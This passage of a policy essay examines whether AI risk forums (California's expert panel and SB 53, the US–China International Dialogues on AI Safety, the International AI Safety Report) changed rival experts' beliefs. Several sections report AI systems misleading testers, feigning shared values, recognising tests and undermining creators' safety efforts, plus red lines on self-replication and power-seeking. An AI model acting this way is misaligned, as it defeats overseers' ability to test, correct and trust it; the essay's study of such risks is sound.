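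The co-directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a stalling tactic. Omaar and IBM's chief executive praised the result. Lewis hoped the process had also made senators better informed, which is plausible but would take years to show in their votes.

The forums were prestigious and included real opponents, and participants described several of the sessions as civil. But the forums lacked professional norms, because the hosts invited most speakers to represent a company, union or campaign, and nobody had to defend a claim against a careful reply. An executive who conceded a point would have done so in front of competitors and the people who might regulate the company. The framework would therefore predict little learning between rivals. There is no evidence that any participant's secondary beliefs about AI risk changed in a lasting way, but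 nobody surveyed the participants, so some may have.

### California's panel

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

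Newsom then turned to three academic leaders: Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former state supreme court justice; and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm university researchers and developers of open models. Other contributors had different priorities. Dawn Song, a senior adviser, had warned about extreme AI risks in a 2024 article with Bengio and Russell. Deborah Raji, who studies bias in facial recognition, had drawn attention to present harms at the first Insight Forum.

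The group worked more like a scientific panel than the Senate forums did. It published a draft on March 18, 2025, and invited comments through a five-question form, described in the industry group AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), followed on June 17. Contributors took part as individual scholars, not as representatives of their institutions, so none had to defend an employer's position. But the governor had chosen the three leaders after rejecting the bill, and none of them had campaigned for it.

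The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers would disclose how they manage risks and outsiders would have ways to check. The group supported whistleblower protections, independent testing and a system for reporting dangerous incidents, but did not draft a law.

The final report records a change on a secondary question. The experts wrote that, since the March draft, evidence had grown that AI could help novices make weapons, as had the evidence behind concerns about losing control of AI. They cited developers' own reports on their latest models. New test results probably mattered more than argument among the members. Because the report was written jointly, it cannot show which members had doubted the danger in March.

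### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It began as a measure to protect whistleblowers and create CalCompute, a public computing cluster. After the report came out, he added requirements for developers to disclose their safety practices. According to a website about CalCompute that reproduces Bommasani and Singer's report, the report informed the bill's final provisions. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

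The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophic harm. Legislators also left out some measures the experts had favoured, including legal protection for outside researchers who test models.

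Li could endorse the report without giving anything up, so her role does not prove that an opponent of regulation had learned from its supporters. When she opposed SB 1047, she also wrote that she was not against AI governance. She objected to making developers liable for what others did with their models and to the duty to shut models down, and the report revived neither idea. Wiener conceded more, but a legislator who has lost to a veto has good reason to follow the advice of the governor's own experts, even if they have not changed his mind.

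Newsom's position is more puzzling. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, so it has the gap he had complained about. The working group considered computing power a useful first filter, best combined with other measures. Its reasoning may have changed his mind about thresholds. He may also have found a crude threshold acceptable because SB 53 attached lighter duties to it.

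The California case fits the hypothesis that expert information can influence brokers even when opponents do not learn. Newsom was between the bill's supporters and a powerful industry, and he had asked for a solution. But the hypothesis assumes that the information changes a broker's views. The report may instead have given Newsom a respectable way to sign a bill he was already willing to accept, which would help explain the new law even if no one learned much.

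Political conditions also made it easier for California to pass a law. Its legislature had already passed a stricter bill and needed only the governor's signature, whereas most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100. Several large developers already published safety policies like those SB 53 requires, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. A similar panel in Washington might have written an equally good report without it leading to a law.

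SB 53 has applied to the largest developers since January 1, 2026. Schumer's party lost its Senate majority in the November 2024 election, before Congress had acted on most of the roadmap. In 2025, Congress passed a narrower law of a kind the hosts had encouraged, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. As of December 2026, it had still not passed a law on the risks of the most advanced models.

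## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

In October 2023, a month after the first Senate forum, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, to discuss the worst harms advanced AI could cause. Four computer scientists convened the meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. All four also work on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chairs. Four more meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have followed. Each of the five produced a joint statement, which all four conveners signed. The framework defines rivals by their beliefs about policy, not their nationality, and these scientists seem to have agreed on the central question before they met. Their record of agreement therefore seems less impressive than it would be if they had started as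 rivals.

### Who meets, and how

The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organises the dialogues. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. FAR.AI announced the forum's independence in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). According to IDAIS, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Local partners co-host the meetings. The partner in Beijing was the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the partners in Shanghai were two research institutes, one headed by Yao.

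A meeting lasts two to four days. Participants discuss research and regulation, draft a statement, and usually present it to officials or former officials before they leave. The organisers publish the statement and the signatories' names, but these don't show who objected to what.

The balance of participants has shifted since the first meeting. IDAIS's published lists of signatories show that four of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley worked at Chinese institutions. In Beijing, 13 of 24 came from China, including the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. The 32 who signed in Shanghai included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute that collects safety commitments from Chinese companies. Western signatories have included Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Mary Robinson, a former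 president of Ireland.

### From red lines to damage control

The Ditchley signatories wrote that AI might pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the full text of their statement. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. They also asked for "red lines" and for the shutdown of any system that crossed them, but did not say what the lines should be. Later statements specified the lines and then moved away from them.

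| Meeting | Red lines | Checks | Deception of overseers by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Undefined; crossing one triggers shutdown of all copies | Independent audits of developers | Not mentioned |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five prohibitions | International audit of national rules, with market access at stake | One of the five prohibitions |
| Venice, September 2024 | The Beijing list, plus early-warning thresholds | Safety cases, and research on how states can verify each other's claims | Covered by the Beijing list |
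| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Global verifiable red lines", with an international body to coordinate | Evaluations before release and monitoring after it | The main subject |
| London, April 2026 | None; dangerous capabilities trigger testing and delays | Leading AI countries build their own capacity to evaluate models | Not mentioned |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the five Beijing red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence", substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. The fifth forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four. The other lines depend on it, since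 a reassuring test result is weak evidence if the system can mislead the testers.

Some of these lines are much easier to test than others. Researchers can put a model on an isolated computer and see whether it can copy itself, but they have no agreed way to measure an "undue" increase in power, so two signatories could have quite different conduct in mind.

In Venice, the participants turned to enforcement. Nathan Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the meeting, reproduces their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Early-warning thresholds would mark the point at which a model comes close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design makes serious harm improbable. States could require independent experts to approve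 it. The signatories also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's claims, such as software audit trails or mechanisms built into AI chips. For emergencies, they proposed an international body to ensure that states adopted minimum precautions, while experts and safety authorities set up incident reports and contingency plans. Futurism criticised the statement for being vague about the risks.

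The Shanghai meeting focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, points out in its *Special Edition* that earlier statements had mostly described such risks as future ones. The participants called for red lines and evaluations, and for research on systems that are safe by design.

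The London signatories wrote about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and hardly mentioned loss of control (full text in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026). The signatories expected attackers with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year and thought that some damage was now likely. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, and developers to give defenders early access to new models and check the identity of other users.

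Advances in AI help explain the change of subject. In Beijing, the signatories had wanted no AI to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. By the time of the London meeting, according to the signatories, leading models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The proposed ban on building this capability was giving way to rules about who could use it. Attackers outside government control also threaten both the United States and China, which may have made them an easier subject for a joint statement than rivalry between the two countries.

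### A national border or a coalition border?

The dialogues' regular participants look more like one coalition than two. They agree that the overall danger is grave and that governments should be able to stop a dangerous system, and together they write proposals and take them to officials.

Most of this agreement predates the dialogues. FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists preventing "worst-case outcomes", including human extinction, among the aims of the first meeting. An invitation on those terms would appeal mainly to people who thought extinction was possible. Before Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed at Ditchley, he had signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the statement on the risk of extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).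 *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

Under the framework, much of what happened at the dialogues would therefore count as learning among allies. Most of the participants' opponents are outside the dialogues. In China, they include officials and companies that put economic growth and self-sufficiency first. In the United States, they include politicians who think safety rules benefit China, and sceptical researchers such as Yann LeCun. A meeting between a Chinese AI safety researcher and a Chinese industrial planner might bring together rival coalitions, even though a meeting between Yao and Bengio does not.

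Nationality may still matter, because people can be allies on AI safety while disagreeing about relations between their countries. China, for example, has usually preferred to discuss global rules within the United Nations, while several Western governments have worked through smaller groups. The Beijing signatories called for "multilateral institutions" without saying which ones. They also wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access" to the benefits, a phrase that both supporters of tight controls and critics of Western monopolies could accept. The recommendations from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London do not mention US export controls on advanced chips, perhaps the most divisive AI question between the US and Chinese governments.

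These would be real disagreements about policy, and the dialogues may have narrowed some of them in private. The public texts show only that the participants either found wording they could all sign or left the subject out.

### Looking for changed minds

Nobody surveyed the participants before and after a meeting. One of the few public accounts by a participant comes from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk. Silicon UK quotes him as finding "remarkable agreement" in Beijing on AI safety and the red lines. His account fits a meeting of people who already agreed at least as well as one in which two days of discussion persuaded doubters, and he does not describe any doubters.

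Zhang comes closer to reporting that he learned something. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, FAR.AI's announcement of the Venice statement, he credits the dialogues with "advancing our understanding of extreme risks of frontier AI". He does not name a belief he gave up or a person who changed his mind, and an organiser's announcement is unlikely to include criticism of the meeting.

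Four people signed every statement, so comparing the statements gives another clue about whether their beliefs changed. In 2023, they wrote that AI "may soon be capable enough" to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. In 2026, they cited controlled studies in which AI helped people plan virology experiments substantially more than the internet alone did, and wrote that by mid-2025 it could assist non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They did not mention deception in 2023, but in 2025 they made a claim about deception in existing systems. These are changes in secondary beliefs, as the framework predicts.

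The signatories probably changed their views because of new evidence. Singer and colleagues note that AI developers had by then published their own reports of models that deceived testers or pretended to share human values. Scientists who followed this research would probably have revised their views without going to Shanghai. No one has compared the signatories with similar experts who never attended.

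It is also hard to find a proposal that one side adopted from the other. The call to spend a third of research budgets on safety appeared at Ditchley, but Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang all co-authored a paper with the same demand that month, so neither side seems to have adopted it from the other at the meeting.

Early-warning thresholds are a better candidate. In July 2024, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow lines to warn that a model was approaching a red line. That September, two of his laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement, which included similar thresholds. A year later, the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as self-replication and strategic deception, and an accompanying technical report tested 18 models against them. The idea could have travelled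 from Shanghai to Venice and back in a more developed form. But Western developers had adopted safety policies with capability thresholds before Zhou's proposal, and the Venice signatories wrote that they were building on those policies. Zhou's laboratory could also have learned from the published policies.

Yao and Zhang's support for delaying the release of open models may not have been a Chinese concession, even though Chinese companies release many of the leading models that anyone can download. Both signed the London text, which argues that delays are especially important for such releases because no one can reverse them. But they had already agreed at Ditchley that governments should register open-source copies, so their signatures in London are consistent with a view they held all along.

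### The Pugwash comparison

Admirers of the dialogues often compare them to the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In 1955, Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists on both sides of the Cold War to meet. The first conference took place in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the partial ban on nuclear tests, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, among other agreements. The Pugwash organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

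The debate over missile defence shows how true opponents can learn from each other. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against ballistic missiles would speed up the arms race, since each side would build more missiles to get through them. Soviet participants disagreed because they thought a defensive weapon was obviously better than an offensive one. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, was still defending such systems in 1967. Over several years of meetings, some influential Soviet scientists came to accept the American argument, and in 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited missile defences. The Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the cost of the systems and the Americans' technical lead, so it is uncertain how much the scientists contributed. Still, the initial disagreement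 was recorded, the argument was specific, and people can trace the later change of position.

The AI dialogues have no recorded example of learning between rivals as clear as the missile-defence case. Their participants agreed on the problem from the start and went on to work out remedies. Less than three years also passed between their first and fifth meetings, while the missile-defence argument took eight years to lead to a treaty.

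The two efforts also differ in their access to power. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and a Soviet academician who changed his mind could take the argument to the state that built them. Private companies build most advanced AI. Gardels hopes that "disinterested scientists" can restrain companies and governments, but several signatories work for AI developers. That may compromise their independence, though it also gives the dialogues access to some of the people who decide what to build.

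### What reached the officials

In Beijing, participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Participants met senior officials again in Shanghai. Just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference there in July 2025, Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the Politburo's 24 members. The official accounts do not include which risks they discussed.

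Some regular participants have had influence at home for years. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan advises China's cabinet, the State Council. They and Yao became leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which experts launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to Western governments' AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think this group may be influencing China's leaders, but that the government probably backs the association mainly to gain a role in global discussions. The association represents China abroad and, as of mid-2025, did not appear to test models itself.

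Chinese policy documents contain ideas similar to those in the dialogues' statements. The action plan released at the 2025 Shanghai conference includes shared safety testing and emergency response. The chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) called for risk warning systems and for AI to remain under human control, and noted the threat to critical infrastructure. The later edition of MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Zhang says many governments, including China's, have used the dialogues as a reference for their policies.

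He may be right, but similar wording does not show where an official got an idea. Emergency planning and human control are common themes in AI policy, and MIRI dates China's interest in global AI governance to 2017 or earlier, at least six years before Ditchley. A direct citation is stronger evidence, and the World Economic Forum (2025) cites the Beijing statement in its proposal for behavioural red lines, although it is a private organisation that cannot enforce them.

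Sceptics can argue that the scientists have mostly reached people without power, or that governments find the meetings useful for their image. The organisers' accounts of the first four dialogues mention senior Chinese officials twice but no serving member of the US government. The Shanghai meeting ended the day before China's flagship AI conference, and in Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, Yao promoted the city as a potential world centre for AI safety governance. A government can gain prestige from hosting worried scientists without slowing down its own companies. But its desire for prestige could still help the scientists, because when officials praise a proposal in public, its supporters can hold them to what they said.

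The US and Chinese governments have now started talking directly. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the start of a dialogue in September, when Xi visited the White House. Hendrycks had signed the Shanghai statement. The scientists may have helped make such talks respectable, but no public document traces the decision to them. The former US officials whom Chow quotes support the talks partly because Washington could find out more about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Officials could learn this without reconsidering their beliefs about AI risk.

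## The International AI Safety Report

Most of the scientists at the international dialogues agreed about the danger of advanced AI before they met. The International AI Safety Report is a better place to look for learning between rivals, because its contributors include both people who fear losing control of AI and people who think that fear is overblown. The report gives governments a review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio chairs it, and the other three conveners of the dialogues, Russell, Yao and Zhang, are among its senior advisers.

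### From Bletchley Park to the second edition

In November 2023, the governments at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead the work and supplied a secretariat. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC as the inspiration. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries find a permanent home for the report.

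An interim edition with 75 contributors came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, with 96, followed in January 2025. The full edition was already out of date when it appeared, because the writers had finished on December 5 and within weeks OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that far exceeded those of earlier systems. Bengio (2025) added a note to *International AI Safety Report* telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained abilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. Partly to avoid such gaps, the team issued two short "key updates" in October and November 2025. The second full edition, with more than 100 contributors, appeared on February 3, 2026.

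### How the team writes an edition

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they produced the second edition. A team of more than 30 writers, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads, drafted the text from published research. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and the team sent a consolidated draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers then decided which comments to act on.

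According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* page on Bengio's website, 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a panel member. The United States is not on the 2026 list, although an official from its Commerce Department sat on the panel for the two earlier editions. The panel gives "technical feedback only". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) stated the same limit in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

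The writers have full discretion over the text, so a government cannot block a sentence as it can in an IPCC summary. But the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Bengio, the chair, belongs to the catastrophic-risk camp, so a sceptic could reasonably worry about him having this much power. The same rules offer some protection by requiring a breadth of views among the experts and an objective account of disagreements, and by barring policy recommendations.

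Companies gained a role only after the interim edition. Bengio (2024) explained in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that he had excluded private-sector input to avoid conflicts of interest. But he noted that companies did much of the relevant research, and he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition. Eighteen companies were reviewing drafts by 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

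In Jenkins-Smith's terms, this is a professionalized forum. Bengio chose the writers for their expertise, and they are supposed to rely on work that describes its methods, states its limitations and discusses possible objections in good faith. Of the forums on AI risk described so far, this one comes closest to the conditions under which rivals should learn, according to the framework.

### Rivals on the list of contributors

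The 2026 contributors include Hinton and Russell, who think advanced AI could be catastrophic, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose book *AI Snake Oil* criticises exaggerated claims about AI. Another contributor, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, led the Biden White House's work on the "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", which dealt with discrimination, privacy and other present harms. Narayanan, Nelson and Russell have advised on all three editions, and Kapoor was a writer on the last two, so they have had more time to influence each other than any pair of speakers at the Senate forums.

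Being listed in the report is weak evidence of what a writer or adviser believes, however. According to the disclaimer in the first two editions, the text "does not represent the views" of Bengio or of any particular writer or adviser. In 2026, the team softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Under either wording, a senior adviser can help with a chapter, disagree with its conclusion and still be listed.

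Contributors may also have had little direct contact. Advisers who comment on a draft deal with the writers rather than with each other. The writers divide up the subjects, so a specialist in privacy could finish a section without arguing with a specialist in loss of control. CSIS's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), a podcast with two of the writers, credits Stephen Casper with the section on technical safeguards. According to MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report*, Tobin South led the 2025 edition's sections on privacy and Shayne Longpre led its section on copyright.

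The reviewers' comments could show how much the two sides engaged with each other, but the published editions, unlike the IPCC's records, contain neither the comments nor the earlier drafts.

### How the editions report disagreement

Under the 2024 rules, the chair and secretariat must seek consensus among the panel members. If that fails, the chair decides, and panel members can publish their differing views in a footnote or an appendix. The rules contain no similar provision for writers or senior advisers. This is an odd way to record a dispute between camps, because governments nominate the panel, while most of the well-known opponents are writers or advisers. For example, Russell and Narayanan could disagree completely about a finding without readers learning of it.

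Only one panel member used this right in the interim edition. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the tone was too negative and might leave policymakers with the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of AI on education, the information people receive and democracy, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Sceptics would probably welcome his comment on tone and the AI ethics camp his comments on coverage, so even this one dissent does not fit a simple division into two camps.

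Neither full edition has a section for differing views. Bengio may have satisfied every panel member, or some may have thought objecting publicly was not worth the trouble. Objections could also have gone into footnotes.

The report's general statements about disagreement have become milder. In 2024 and 2025, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but in 2026 they wrote that they "differ on some points". The summaries also present particular disputes differently. In the 2024 summary, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The 2026 summary lists a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible, but does not mention that experts disagree about which is most likely.

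Loss of control received similar treatment. The January 2025 summary divided experts into those who considered it implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who thought the risk modest but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 summary omits this division. The writers may just have been saving space for the longer chapters, but a reader could easily conclude that the experts had moved closer together.

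Earlier summaries of the International AI Safety Report mentioned economists who expected new jobs to make up for lost ones. The 2026 edition added the view of economists who thought automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. It also included capability forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, which should make disagreements about future progress easier to see.

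### The same findings in three editions

The summaries of the three editions cover several of the same secondary questions, and most of the findings became more worrying.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current AI poses this risk | AI gives some help with known weapons, and one developer raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices |
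| Cyberattacks | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity | Criminals and state-linked attackers use AI in their operations |
| Loss of control | Broad consensus that current AI lacks the necessary abilities | The same consensus, with modest progress towards those abilities | Current AI lacks the abilities but is improving, and models more often recognise tests |

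The team revised its findings on specific questions without taking a position on whether AI is too dangerous to build, which looks like the pattern Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted. But the contributors could have approved all three versions of the report without changing their minds, because the "current" AI systems had changed, from ones like GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 in May 2024 to ones like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by February 2026.

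The writers also changed. Of the 33 people listed in writing roles in the 2026 edition, 20 had not been among the writers in January 2025. Those who left included the bias researcher Deborah Raji and Emma Strubell, known for research on AI's energy use. The newcomers included Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which studies how society could prepare for very advanced AI. As with the IPCC, turnover may explain part of the change in the text, although some of the newcomers work on AI ethics.

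Some of the wording lets rivals accept the same sentence for different reasons. In 2026, the team wrote that developers had added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. A worried expert may read this account of the companies' reasons as evidence of danger, while a sceptic may accept every word and think the companies were being cautious or benefit from making their products sound powerful. The summary adds that practical obstacles outside the computer, such as getting hold of materials, are hard to assess, so a sceptic who signed off on this text would have conceded very little.

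### Did any contributors change their minds?

Contributors' individual writing is better evidence of learning than the joint text. The clearest example is Bengio's note on o3, which said that the model had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, "including myself", had thought was out of reach until recently. He publicly admitted that he had been wrong about a specific ability of AI, which is a secondary belief. But he changed his mind because of a test result, not because of a rival, and the result added to the worry he already had.

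Narayanan and Kapoor changed their views much less on how to prevent misuse. In March 2024, before Kapoor was first listed as a writer of the report, they argued in a blog post that safety is not a property of a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they concluded that the main defences against misuse have to be elsewhere, for example in email filters. In April 2025, three months after the first full edition came out, they again argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that most defences belong outside the model, and again used phishing emails as an example. The essay shows no sign that a year of work on the report affected their views on this question.

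Their ideas may have influenced the report instead. In the same essay, they argued that governments should prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. The 2026 edition has a new section on building societal resilience, which did not have its own section in 2025. Worried experts may have learned from sceptics here, but researchers concerned about severe risks had made a similar argument. In 2024, Jamie Bernardi, Markus Anderljung and others published a paper on how society could adapt to advanced AI, and Bernardi and Anderljung both informally reviewed the 2026 edition. The writers could have taken the idea from either group or from both.

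Rishi Bommasani, a writer on every edition, comes closest to having changed his position on biological misuse. In February 2024, he and Kapoor led a paper on the risks of models anyone can download. They concluded that researchers had too little evidence to say how much such models added to the danger from existing technology, such as search engines. He was later one of the main writers of the California report, which described growing evidence that AI could help novices make weapons.

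These two positions are consistent, because a person can ask for better evidence and then accept it once it exists. Accepting it would still count as policy-oriented learning if Bommasani's own estimate of the danger rose and stayed higher. But he wrote both texts with many other people, and nothing in either suggests that a fellow contributor to the international report persuaded him.

Seoighe's position also seems to have stayed much the same. In 2024 he had objected to the report's tone without denying that the risks existed. In an interview about the January 2025 edition for Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*, he accepted that there were risks of cyberattacks, misuse and loss of control. He said that nobody knew how large they were or how soon they might materialise, and that much of the disagreement had been about this. His account suggests that panel members argued more about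 the size and timing of the dangers than about whether they were real. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 forecasting project also disagreed largely about timing.

These cases involve only a few of the report's more than 100 contributors, and most experts don't publish an essay when they become slightly more or less worried. Many contributors could have changed their minds slightly without any public sign of it. Without a private record of what contributors believed earlier, readers can see that the text changed but can't tell from the public record whose beliefs changed.

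The panel members may have learned more than the rivals. Many are officials or government advisers, and they will promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. Any who act as policy brokers could carry the report's influence into governments even if Russell and Narayanan never persuade each other. However, nobody has surveyed the panel either, and promoting the findings is part of the members' job whether or not they learned anything new from them.

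### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 edition introduced the term "evidence dilemma", which the team has used ever since. AI can improve substantially within months, but researchers need time to find out what harm it does. Governments that act on weak evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late to prevent serious harm.

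Bengio suggested that early-warning systems could ease the dilemma. For example, a developer can commit to adding specific safeguards if testers find a dangerous ability. Some companies and governments had already adopted a second approach, which requires developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Both approaches let people agree on how to respond to a result before they know what it will be.

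Sceptics can accept the dilemma more easily than the language of the interim edition, whose conclusion appealed to the precautionary principle in calling for urgent efforts to understand and address the risks. The newer phrase also describes premature action as a mistake. But it doesn't specify which mistake is worse, and the answer depends largely on policy core beliefs, such as how serious someone thinks the overall danger is. Two contributors could agree that the dilemma exists and still want opposite laws. The phrase is useful mainly because it describes their dispute in terms neither would reject.

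### Why the second edition left out bias and privacy

The January 2025 edition had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In 2026, the team dropped all four to concentrate on "emerging risks", which it defined as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report also no longer has separate sections on market concentration or the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. Together, these subjects cover much of what the AI ethics camp cares about most. The team still covered some present harms, including scams, sexual images made without consent, job losses and overreliance on chatbots.

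In May 2024, Bengio promised that the report would say more about the environment, and he wanted it to say more about unequal access to AI. The first full edition had a section on each. Seoighe's dissent had asked for more on human rights. Less than two years later, the team reversed the direction of the earlier editions and left human rights, fairness and privacy largely to others.

Bengio wrote that he had narrowed the report's scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement other assessments, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI. He and his colleagues also argued that careful analysis is most valuable where scientific understanding is most limited, because the evidence dilemma is most acute there. They pointed out that the governments at Bletchley had stressed the particular risks of the most advanced systems.

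These reasons are plausible. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a similar division of labour eighteen months earlier. It proposed a broad assessment through the UN and a separate annual one, led by independent scientists and limited to the risks of advanced AI. It warned that producing both in one organisation could make the narrower assessment slower and less focused. A team that needs to publish every year also has good reason to limit what it covers.

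The change also removed the questions that would have required the camps to deal with each other. In the framework, rivals can learn when a secondary belief of one side touches a core belief of the other. The January 2025 edition had several such overlaps. In that edition's summary of copyright, for example, Bengio's team explained that legal uncertainty was leading companies to share less about their training data, which made safety research harder for outsiders. This gave people who worried only about catastrophe a reason to care about a dispute between artists and AI companies, and let people who cared mainly about artists see that catastrophe researchers wanted the same records opened.

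A narrower edition has fewer opportunities of this kind. The team no longer has to decide how to divide space between discrimination and loss of control, a question close to the central dispute between the camps. That probably made the second edition easier to write. It also means a smooth drafting process would be weaker evidence that the camps had come to understand each other.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Bengio narrowed the scope to avoid an argument. Kapoor and Narayanan could still disagree with Russell about biological misuse or loss of control, and they may have examined those subjects more closely because there were fewer others. But the framework gives little reason to expect more learning from the change, because the remaining questions include those with the least shared evidence. Bias is better documented, so worried experts might have found it easier to learn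 from bias specialists.

The division of labour was still mostly a plan in February 2026, because the UN panel had not yet published a report. Its preliminary report came out that July and, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), covers human rights, democracy and environmental effects as well as security. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa, so he now helps lead an assessment of subjects he had removed from the International AI Safety Report.

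## The United Nations advisory body and scientific panel on AI

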